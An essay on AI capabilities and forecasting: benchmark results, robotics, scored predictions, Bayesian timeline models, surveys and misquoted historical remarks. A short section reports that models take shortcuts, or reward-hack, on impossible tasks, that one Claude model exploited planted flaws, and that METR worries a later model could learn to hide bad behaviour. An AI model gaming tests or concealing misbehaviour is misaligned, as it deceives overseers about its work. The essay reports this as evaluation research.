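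The scores measure different things. People keep their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter tests the model under conditions closer to theirs. The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, and it is fairer for comparing companies. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the higher figure. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports then compared it with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. On that harness alone, scores rose from 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 62.7 for Astra, which is still a very fast improvement.

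*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that how well systems do on these games depends on perception rather than planning. That may be true of weaker systems, which struggle to find objects in a grid of numbers, but it can't fully explain the results for Astra, whose score rose by 37 points when it kept more of its own reasoning. Poor memory is an odd weakness for a machine, since it was one of the human failings that Feynman contrasted with computers.

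ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level intelligence. Unlike much of ordinary life, the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action always has the same result in the same situation.

### Seeing and handling things

Moravec expected machines to match people last in perception and movement. ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about this, because the models receive each picture as text and never have to move anything.

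BabyVision is a test of 388 questions that depend on looking rather than knowledge, such as which object a tangled line leads to. *VISTA* reports that 16 adults got 95 per cent of the maze questions and 89.5 per cent of the line-following questions right. In January 2026 the test's developers reported an adult average of 94.1 per cent across all questions. The best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 per cent, below a group of six-year-olds. Language models could already solve mathematical problems that most adults cannot, so the results fit Moravec's observation that perception is harder for machines than reasoning.

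Robots were further behind at handling objects. In the BEHAVIOR challenge at the end of 2025, teams programmed simulated robots to do 50 household tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The winning entry earned 26 per cent of the available credit. Earlier that year, the company Physical Intelligence had shown real robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but the robots still made mistakes that a person would not.

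Driving has gone better, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Driving depends on sight and movement, and Simon had listed a form of it among the jobs where people would keep their greatest advantage. But a driving system has to control little more than the car's speed and direction, and it mostly has to avoid touching things. A robot that folds a shirt has to control many joints at once and handle a material that changes shape as it moves.

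Robots are worse at using their hands than language models are at using language, which fits Moravec's argument. The amount of available training data may explain this gap equally well, and it also fits the late success of machine translation. People have put trillions of words online, but very few recordings of the forces in their fingers. If the shortage of such recordings is the main obstacle, robots should improve as companies collect more of them, even at skills that evolved long ago.

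### Whether weaknesses shrink with capability

A lower error rate doesn't always mean a weakness has shrunk. A model may only have learned the answer to a famous question, as Jev seems to have done, and cheating can move to harder tasks or become harder to detect. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour was easy to detect. It said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to hide it.

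| Weakness | Change as capability grows | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect with plain numbers | GPT-4 erred about as often as people; leading models of 2026 make almost no errors | Shrinks |
| Conjunction fallacy | Common in GPT-4, rarer than in people in GPT-5, absent in Claude Opus 4.6; familiar wording may flatter the scores | Shrinks, with some doubt |
| Learning a new game | Standard scores rose from 0.4% to 62.7% over three OpenAI models | Shrinks |
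| Taking shortcuts | Less common on some ordinary tasks, more common on impossible ones | Persists |
| Anchoring in decisions with no known answer | Present in all seven of Kraishan's models and unaffected by more thinking | Persists |
| Estimates that reverse as a dose rises | About 30% in larger and smaller Claude models | Persists |
| Hallucination at a fixed willingness to decline | The two 2025 results change knowledge and willingness to decline together or use different tests | Not yet measured |
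| Backward framing | Seven models of similar age, five questions, no human group | Not yet measured |
| Handling objects | Single results from different robots and tasks | Not yet measured |

The weaknesses that have shrunk are mostly in tasks with a definite answer that a model can reach by calculating or remembering more. Simon's account fits them well, because these weaknesses faded when models got more of the resource they lacked. Treating them as a permanent feature of language models was a mistake.

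Shortcuts fit Feynman's remark about necessary weaknesses better than human biases do, since stronger models still take shortcuts. But shortcuts don't seem strictly necessary. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used none of the available shortcuts and completed more than 86 per cent of the tasks. The later Claude Sonnet 4.6 used flaws planted in Roth and colleagues' games, so good behaviour on one test is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

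## What the record of past forecasts says about near-term progress

Some researchers and company heads now say that human-level machine intelligence may be only a few years away. Skeptics often cite past forecasts of machine intelligence that failed, while supporters cite past claims that machines could not do things they later did.

### Seventy years of promises

Sceptics note that well-informed people have predicted human-level machine intelligence since the 1950s, and that the predicted dates kept passing without it. Each time, the forecasters could point to real progress. If they were still wrong so often, their successors' forecasts deserve less confidence.

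In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes a cycle of "AI springs", when confident forecasts attract money, followed by AI winters. She thinks the cycle repeats because researchers still understand too little about intelligence to tell how far they have come. If she is right, better machines alone will not make forecasts more reliable.

Her opening example is a series of failed predictions about self-driving cars. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020. *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million within a year.

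In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that what looks like a single last step to machine intelligence may turn out to be many. Once the first researchers had programmable computers, they thought that only the programming remained. People now say that only more computing power or better software agents remain. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to take decades to turn new methods into products and reorganise work around them, so even a correct forecast of laboratory progress may be a poor forecast of economic change.

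### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell traces the overconfidence to four assumptions:

1. **Success in a narrow field is a step towards general intelligence.** This is the first-step fallacy that Dreyfus described. Mitchell finds the phrase "first step", or something like it, in claims about Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3.
2. **What is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines.** In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, engineers can probably automate it now or soon. But people can see in under a second that a friend is upset, and they do it with a great deal of knowledge that they don't notice using.
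3. **Programs do what their names suggest.** In 1976 Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He told them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. A program that beats people on a "reading comprehension" test may only have found a statistical pattern in the questions.
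4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Mitchell cites evidence that human thought depends on the body and the emotions. A machine with as much computing power as a brain could therefore still lack something that it needs.

McDermott's warning about names has held up well. The model Jev always solved a famous probability problem and always failed an edited version of it. Someone who read only the name of the test would have thought Jev was good at reasoning.

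The second fallacy Mitchell described is now a less useful guide to which tasks are hard for machines. In 2021 she listed three things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines: making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking along a crowded pavement. Language models now often pass for people in short text conversations, but in early 2026 they still lagged behind young children on the BabyVision benchmark.

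Language models also pose a problem for the argument that intelligence requires a body, since they have no body and can do much of what people do with words. But they learned from text written by people with bodies.

If all four assumptions are false, that removes some bad reasons for expecting human-level machine intelligence soon, but a forecaster who makes none of them could still predict an early date.

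### The record of denials

People who reject the discount say the early failures had a cause that no longer applies. Early computers were so slow that perhaps no program could have made one as intelligent as a person. On this view, the failures of the 1960s are evidence about the computers of that time, not about current ones. The famous forecasts also came from only a few people.

They add that people who said what computers would never do have a poor record too. Dreyfus was wrong about chess and Lighthill about handwriting. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, but it took nineteen. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane found it hard to imagine a set of rules that could replace a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. Driverless taxis now make that turn in several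 American cities.

Some forecasts about driving were too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Levy and Murnane thought it was too hard to automate, while the forecasters of 2015 to 2019 thought it was nearly automated. Self-driving cars did arrive, but later than those forecasters promised.

When a machine does something sceptics said no machine ever would, that is good evidence against other claims of "never", but it doesn't show how soon further advances will come. Many sceptics had only said "not soon", and they were usually right. Claude Shannon's view in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off looks good today, although in 1961, in a remark quoted by Mitchell, he expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

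The argument from weak machines also gives some reason to doubt that more computing power will be enough. Turing in 1950 and the Dartmouth group in 1955 knew how small their computers were but still thought programming was the main obstacle. If they were wrong about how much computing power intelligence needs, researchers who say that today's methods need only more computing power could be wrong about what else intelligence needs.

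### Counting the forecasts

Collecting as many forecasts as possible is one way to avoid arguing from famous examples. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes 257 predictions about AI, made between 1950 and 2012, that two researchers found online. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding dates after 2100. Over a third of the forecasters put it between 15 and 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Failed forecasts followed the same pattern as those whose dates were still to come. Armstrong and colleagues found no support for a popular joke that forecasters choose a date just early enough to save themselves from death.

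When forecasts keep putting machine intelligence about 20 years away, the predicted date gets a year later with every year that passes. If the forecasters had been measuring real progress, the wait they predicted should have shrunk. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that these dates contain little useful information.

That conclusion applies to the forecasters in the collection, and Muehlhauser found that they were a narrow group. He sorted a version with 65 forecasts into four categories:

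| Who made the forecast | Number printed |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 29 |

These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The 29 may be a misprint for 19, which would give the right total. It would also fit Muehlhauser's statement that the first three categories make up about 70 per cent of the forecasts, since 46 of 65 is 71 per cent.

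The people who searched for the forecasts worked for an institute co-founded by one of the futurists, so they probably found forecasts by people they already knew about. Members of a close-knit group also influence one another, so eighteen forecasts from such a group are weaker evidence than eighteen from people who don't know one another.

The collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, so the phrase "promised for seventy years" also overstates how steadily the promises came. Two of the three came from Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz, and both men worked from trends in computing power. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems that companies could sell. By 1977 John McCarthy was saying that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that he was unlikely to be wrong and his listeners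 learned very little.

The case for discounting forecasts therefore rests mostly on a burst of optimistic forecasts by a few scientists before the early 1970s. Many of the later forecasts in the collection were for dates that had not yet come when Armstrong and Muehlhauser studied them.

### Experts, outsiders and models

Armstrong and colleagues also asked why experts do badly at predicting AI. Earlier research had found that experts judge well when a problem repeats, when they can break it into parts, and when they soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster makes similar predictions every day and can check them the next, but someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years may never find out whether they were right, and has no earlier arrivals of human-level AI to learn from.

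"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" examines five predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's attack on the field. According to the paper, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by any standard available at the time, because its members had built machines and solved hard problems. But Dreyfus was right about far more, even though he was an outsider with no technical record.

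Muehlhauser is less sure that the mistake was unavoidable. He guesses that if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in the 1960s, mostly talking to optimists, he might have believed them. He thinks that with more than 40 hours he would have sided with the sceptics Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing what happened next, which makes this guess hard to trust.

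The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the predictions best suited to scoring. In 1999 he published many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues divided into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

| Assessment | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
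| Impossible to classify | 11% |

Volunteers judged Kurzweil's forecasts favourably in 42 per cent of their assessments, or 48 per cent excluding the statements they couldn't classify. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil, reviewing his own forecasts, gave himself 102 out of 108. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement of his own record.

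More generally, they concluded that forecasts from an explicit model beat forecasts from expert intuition. This agrees with research comparing clinicians' judgement with formulas, but the case studies support it only weakly. Kurzweil's model predicted faster computers, but he had to use his judgement to predict what people would do with them. Dreyfus had no mathematical model and expected the pattern of early success and later difficulty to continue.

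Armstrong and colleagues distinguish between "grind" and "insight", which is useful for judging present forecasts. Grind is work that will succeed with enough effort and money, such as making chips smaller. Insight requires an idea that nobody has had yet, such as a proof of a famous mathematical conjecture. People can often predict how long grind will take, but nobody knows how to do the same for insight. Trends in computing are therefore a good guide to the date of human-level machine intelligence if it needs only larger versions of existing systems, but they may give a false sense of precision if it needs new ideas.

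### How much seventy failures should count

A simple model shows how much past failure should lower expectations of near-term progress, based on how likely early success seemed at the start.

We can treat each year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 as one attempt to build machine intelligence. Let *f* be the chance of success a person gave the first year. She lowers her estimate after each failure because the problem now looks harder. In a common version of this model, her chance for the next year after *n* failures is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*). Someone who starts at 1/2 moves to 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two, while someone who starts at 1/300 moves to 1/301 after one.

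To get the chance that the next *m* years all fail, multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels, and this leaves

chance of success within *m* years = 1 − (*n* + 1/*f* − 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

The formula gives the view from 1956 when *n* = 0 and from 2026 when *n* = 70. The table uses *m* = 10.

| Chance given to the first year | Success within ten years, seen from 1956 | Chance of 70 failures in a row | Success within ten years, seen from 2026 |
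|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 90.9% | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| 1/20 | 34.5% | 21.3% | 10.1% |
| 1/100 | 9.2% | 58.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 81.0% | 2.6% |

The person in the top row expected success almost at once and thought 70 failures in a row had only a 1 in 71 chance, so those failures change her estimate greatly. They barely change the estimate of the person in the bottom row, who expected a long wait.

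Suppose that someone in 1956 gave the optimist and the pessimist equal chances of being right. His estimate for the next ten years would have been 47 per cent. By 2026 he should have almost abandoned the optimist's view, because the actual history was about 58 times less likely on that view than on the pessimist's. His estimate for the ten years after 2026 would then be 2.8 per cent. In this model the sceptics are right that failure discredits people who expected quick success, but failure gives hardly any reason to become more pessimistic than the people who expected slow progress from the beginning.

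*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, developed this method. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. It estimated the probability that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036, given that nobody had by the end of 2020. After 64 years without success and with 16 years to go, the formula gives 20 per cent if the chance of success in the first year is assumed to be 1/2, and 4 per cent if it is assumed to be 1/300.

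Davidson rejected a first-year chance of 1/2 as absurdly high for a difficult new science. He looked at comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build, and favoured a chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He called this choice highly subjective, and it affects the answer more than any other choice.

Davidson then redefined an attempt as a fixed percentage increase in either the total work that researchers have done or the computing power behind the largest AI systems, instead of a calendar year. Both were growing quickly, and faster growth means more attempts per decade. If an attempt is a doubling of computing power, a decade contains 20 attempts when computing power doubles every six months, but only five when it doubles every two years. His central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 per cent with calendar years to 8 per cent with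 researchers' work and 15 per cent with computing power.

Davidson also tried starting the count in 2000, to reflect the view that the early machines were too weak to have had a real chance. With a first-year chance of 1/100, this raised the calendar-year estimate from 9 to 12 per cent. Combining the different versions, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18. He concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Anyone who puts the chance much below 5 per cent must either have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or be relying on evidence outside the model.

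The model leaves out a great deal of evidence. It gives the same answer whether the best program in the world proves theorems from *Principia Mathematica* or writes most of a company's software. Davidson excluded this information on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could then adjust. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an explanation of his method, objected that there was no clear-cut "first trial" that anyone could sensibly assign a probability. Davidson answers that the years needn't literally be separate attempts, since the method only has to produce a reasonable spread of possible dates. That is fair, but it means the result is a consistent statement of one's expectations rather than a measurement.

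### Moravec's forecast from computing power

Moravec tried to avoid both guesswork and the history of failure. In *Mind Children* he calculated when computers would match the brain's computing power:

1. He compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and movement, and estimated that the retina does the work of about a billion calculations a second.
2. He scaled this up by the number of neurons in the whole brain and got about 10 trillion calculations a second.
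3. He plotted how quickly the price of computing had fallen and extended the line.

By this method, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the brain's power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. He titled the section "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, raised his estimate of the brain's power to 100 trillion by scaling up from the retina by a factor of 100,000 instead of about 10,000. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his later account of these forecasts, explains that he had switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, this tenfold increase delays the forecast date by only five years.

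Computer hardware reached the forecast speeds on time or early. In 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could do more than 10 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second, and by 2025 a $2,000 card could do 100 trillion. Neither card made a computer as intelligent as a person, though Moravec's date for human equivalence is still two years away.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that it is a mistake to forecast machine intelligence from the brain's computing power. He compares this to forecasting from the brain's use of electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected human-level intelligence as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A brain and a program may use computing power as differently as they use electricity, so we can't assume that a program would need as much as the brain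 uses.

Training a modern language model can take far more computation than a human brain performs in decades. A brain that performs 10 trillion operations a second performs about 10²² in thirty years. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, roughly 2,000 times as many, and GPT-4 could not do the whole range of human intellectual work. If a machine could need a million times as many operations as the brain, the forecast date moves 30 years later at the same rate of price decline, and the forecast loses most of its value.

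*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay in dialogue form, begins with Moravec predicting strong AI in about 2010. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano called this a misreading. He thought the forecast in Moravec's book was closer to "between 2010 and 2030", with a wide margin of error. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found predictions in the book of human-equivalent power in a personal computer after 40 years, and of machines that surpass people in every important way within 50.

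Carl Shulman defended the use of computing power in the same discussion because it had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, making computing power the largest change to track. According to Christiano, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power if it had a modern program, or at less than a thousandth of the cost if it had modern hardware. By that measure, hardware had improved more than software. But he added that the old programs could hardly reach the 2015 standard of play on any hardware, which makes software look far more important.

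The chess figures support a limited version of Moravec's argument. Faster computers made new methods possible, and researchers found some of them fairly soon afterwards. Forecasters can therefore use computing power to predict reasonably well when a method will become practical to run, but not whether anyone will have found it by then.

Yudkowsky's real target was Ajeya Cotra's longer 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which also used comparisons with biology. According to *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected the method but expected transformative AI sooner than the report forecast. In 2022 Cotra brought her own 50 per cent date forward to about 2040.

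### Recent forecasts

Forecasts about particular tests are easier to score because they can be checked soon. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict results on several AI tests a year ahead. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, to be about 13 per cent, but it was 50 per cent. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of whether programs can still recognise images that have been deliberately altered to fool them.

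In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical expert said 2030 and the typical superforecaster said 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, made the opposite error. In its scenario, AI systems take over most programming and then most AI research during 2027, and far exceed human ability by the end of that year. The authors later compared the early stages of the scenario with actual events and judged that progress was slower than they had described. But they had presented the scenario as one plausible course, and some of them already expected the process to take longer.

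| Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2008: AI passes human level | Mid-2020s | No general agreement that any system has done so | Disputed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, 2015: Facebook's goal is to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition | 2020–2025 | Adults still far ahead on BabyVision in January 2026 | Too optimistic |
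| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million fully self-driving Teslas | 2020 | None by then | Too optimistic |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021: 13% on MATH | Mid-2022 | 50% | Too pessimistic |
| AI experts, 2022: Olympiad gold | 2030 | July 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold | 2035 | July 2025 | Too pessimistic |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: AI research largely automated | 2027 | Its authors judge the early stages slower than the scenario | Too optimistic so far |

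In these cases, people underestimated progress on mathematics tests and were too optimistic about when machines would drive cars, see as well as people or take over a whole kind of work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because a test has clear answers and doesn't require anyone to change how they live or work. But a few well-known cases can't establish a general rule. The optimists on the list also had companies to promote or a warning to publicise, while the panels were paid or ranked for accuracy.

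*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of forecasting methods, notes that the field lacks enough resolved forecasts to check calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five. A forecaster can demonstrate good calibration on elections or test scores after a few years, but nobody has a comparable record for human-level machine intelligence. A good record of predicting scores on the MATH benchmark may not carry over to that question.

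### What surveys of researchers say

A survey includes people who would never publish a forecast of their own, but its results depend heavily on the exact questions researchers ask.

| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Year with a 50% chance, typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Grace's group, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2060 |
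| Grace's group, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Grace's group, 2022 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2164 |
| Grace's group, 2023 | The same | 2116 |

In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about when machines would be able to do every task or every occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the typical date given for occupations was 69 years later. In a report drafted by language models and checked by people, Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But the questionnaire told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Many respondents had probably never worked out a consistent view and answered according to whether the question said "task" or "occupation".

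Other changes of wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording can't explain that change, because Grace's group used the same wording both times. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and many researchers may have reacted to it. Such a large reaction to one year's news suggests that either the news was very informative or the earlier estimates were based on little evidence.

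Sarma and colleagues report that prediction platforms and models of computing power have also moved towards earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had fallen from about 50 years to about five by 2025. They think agreement between several methods strengthens the evidence. It does so less than it would if the methods were fully independent, because the people who answer surveys, bet on dates and build the models all read about the same new systems.

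The 2023 respondents answered before any company had released a reasoning model, so their dates are a poor guide to what researchers think now. They gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, so if that doesn't happen, it will count only slightly against their forecast.

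## How old remarks are quoted in present debates

Most people encounter the early forecasters through single quoted sentences, and few ever see a survey of researchers or a scored list of forecasts. Writers quote these sentences to support a claim about present AI, usually for one of three purposes.

Some writers quote an old remark as a warning against hype. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, quotes the Dartmouth conjecture that a machine can simulate every feature of intelligence. He thinks the proposal was extremely confident and that it proved too optimistic over the next decades. The conjecture is a poor example of this, because it has no deadline and a shortage of funding can't refute it. The proposal's hope of a significant advance in one summer, which he also mentions, is a better example. He then argues that the pattern has reversed, with AI now able to do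 more than people are prepared for, and that governments should therefore act soon.

Silva, in *We Have Been Here Before*, gives the same kind of warning but is less careful with the quotations. He quotes Simon's sentence about machines doing any work a man can do, but dates it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, and leaves out the jobs Simon expected people to keep. He also writes that the Dartmouth group thought a summer might be enough to simulate intelligence, when they had hoped only for an advance on one or more problems. Silva's general point still holds despite these errors, because Simon was wrong.

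Other writers quote famous scientists as authorities when they warn of a danger. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by experts led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, traces the fear of losing control of machines back to Turing, Good and Wiener. Their remarks show that the fear is not new, but not that it is justified, and the three men had different reasons for it.

A third group quotes old remarks as proof of foresight. In May 2025 Open Culture recalled Feynman's comment about the "necessary weaknesses of intelligence" and suggested that any sufficiently smart machine may look a bit stupid. A remark chosen because it came true is weak evidence of good judgement. If a hundred people each make a guess with a one in ten chance of being right, about ten will seem to have had foresight, and later writers will quote those ten.

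### Dartmouth's anniversary

Dartmouth held a conference, "AI at 70: What Must Remain Human?", from 29 to 31 October 2026. In the months before it, the college described the question behind the original 1956 conference in several ways. *Celebrating an AI Milestone and Guiding the Future* (Dartmouth News, 2026) said the question was whether machines could think. Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, said it was whether machines could simulate intelligence at all (quoted in Dartmouth, 2026). The event page, Dartmouth's *"What Must Remain Human?" Conference*, said it was how machines could think.

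The last version is the closest. McCarthy and colleagues assumed that machines could simulate intelligence and asked for money to find out how. Turing had set aside the question "Can machines think?" in 1950 as too vague.

This small difference helps the organisers. If the founders asked whether machines could simulate intelligence at all, their question now looks answered, and the natural next question seems to be what people should keep for themselves. Beilock said that Dartmouth started this conversation in 1956 and has a responsibility to continue it. Yet Görgen points out that the proposal listed only technical concerns and did not mention jobs, incomes or economic power.

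Other people were already discussing human judgement and accountability before the Dartmouth proposal. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an essay that Wiener drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he warned that factories with almost no employees could bring an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". A conference on those subjects draws more on Wiener than on the Dartmouth proposal.

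An audience member at the conference asked about parallels between AI regulation and an older policy, the regulation of nuclear weapons. Dartmouth's *Short Takes From the AI at 70 Conference* (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the comparison soon breaks down. Governments can control the scarce material and the knowledge that a bomb requires, she said, but it is probably too late to do that with AI. OpenAI has an interest in how governments regulate it, so her conclusion needs checking. But her approach was sensible, because she considered why the old policy worked and whether that reason still holds.

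### Minsky in *Life* magazine

Darrach (1970) described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life*. He reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level.

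Writers still repeat this as Minsky's forecast. Boys Who Cried AI's *Marvin Minsky*, an entry in an online catalogue of failed predictions, gives it a due date of 1978. AIWS.net's *This week in The History of AI* also repeats it and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog".

There is some reason to think that Minsky said it:

- Darrach printed the words as a direct quotation from a recent conversation. He wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom wanted 15 years instead.
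- Minsky had already written in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.
- He liked to provoke people. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls preparing to interview him in 1993. A former associate mentioned Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised Horgan to use nothing that Minsky didn't say three times.

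The evidence against the quotation is stronger. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that report that Minsky denied the quotation and wrote a rebuttal when the article appeared. He could not have been covering up a missed deadline, because the deadline was still years away. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made the quotation up. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

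Darrach's opening scene is also doubtful. He describes a scientist typing an instruction to push a block off a platform, and the robot obeying. Raphael said that the staff were changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Cyberneticzoo, a website about old robots, cites a 1976 book in which Raphael wrote that his team replaced nearly everything except the vehicle between late 1969 and the end of 1971. This fits his complaint, though it also comes from him. According to the site, Shakey had performed almost the same task in October 1969, a year before the article. Darrach may have seen a film or heard a description and written as if he had been in the room.

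Minsky's own memory isn't fully reliable either. He later said that in 1970 he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years to build. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so he may have been remembering a later opinion.

The quotation is too doubtful to count as a forecast. The sentence from 1967, which Minsky published himself, is a better example of his optimism. It puts the deadline in the 1990s instead of 1978, so the forecast was still wrong but less extreme. The same doubt applies to another line in the article, in which Minsky supposedly said that machines might keep people as pets if people were lucky. Some writers quote that line as a warning.

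### The perceptron in the newspapers

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose research was funded by the US Navy, demonstrated his perceptron, an early neural network, to reporters in Washington. The network ran as a program on an IBM 704, and after about fifty attempts it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The next day the *New York Times* printed a report from the news agency UPI. People often quote its first sentence as Rosenblatt's words, but the reporter wrote it and attributed the expectations in it to the Navy.

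| Claim in the report | Who made it | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious | The Navy | Expected |
| The first perceptron able to read and write will be ready in about a year, for $100,000 | The Navy | Expected |
| It will be the first device to think as the human brain does | Rosenblatt | Stated |
| Perceptrons could explore other planets | Rosenblatt | "Might" |
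| People could build brains that reproduce themselves on an assembly line and are conscious | Rosenblatt | Possible in principle |
| Later perceptrons will recognise people and translate speech instantly | Nobody named | Predicted |

In the news report, Rosenblatt called machine consciousness possible in principle, while the Navy expected it. Either a Navy official or the reporter had turned a claim with no deadline into an expectation about a machine under development, and the report doesn't show which. Rosenblatt was partly to blame, since he spoke of thinking as the brain does when the machine had only told left from right. In a 1962 book he compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and insisted that the perceptron was first of all a model of the brain. He objected to the exaggeration but, unlike Minsky, did not say that a journalist had invented his words.

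People now cite the report as an example of both hype and foresight. Those who see hype can point out that in 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book of proofs about what simple perceptrons can't do, and that research funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing.

A small example shows this kind of limit. Suppose we want a single artificial neuron to output "yes" when exactly one of two lights is on. It adds a weight *a* if the first light is on and *b* if the second is on, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

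1. With both lights off the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* is at least 0.
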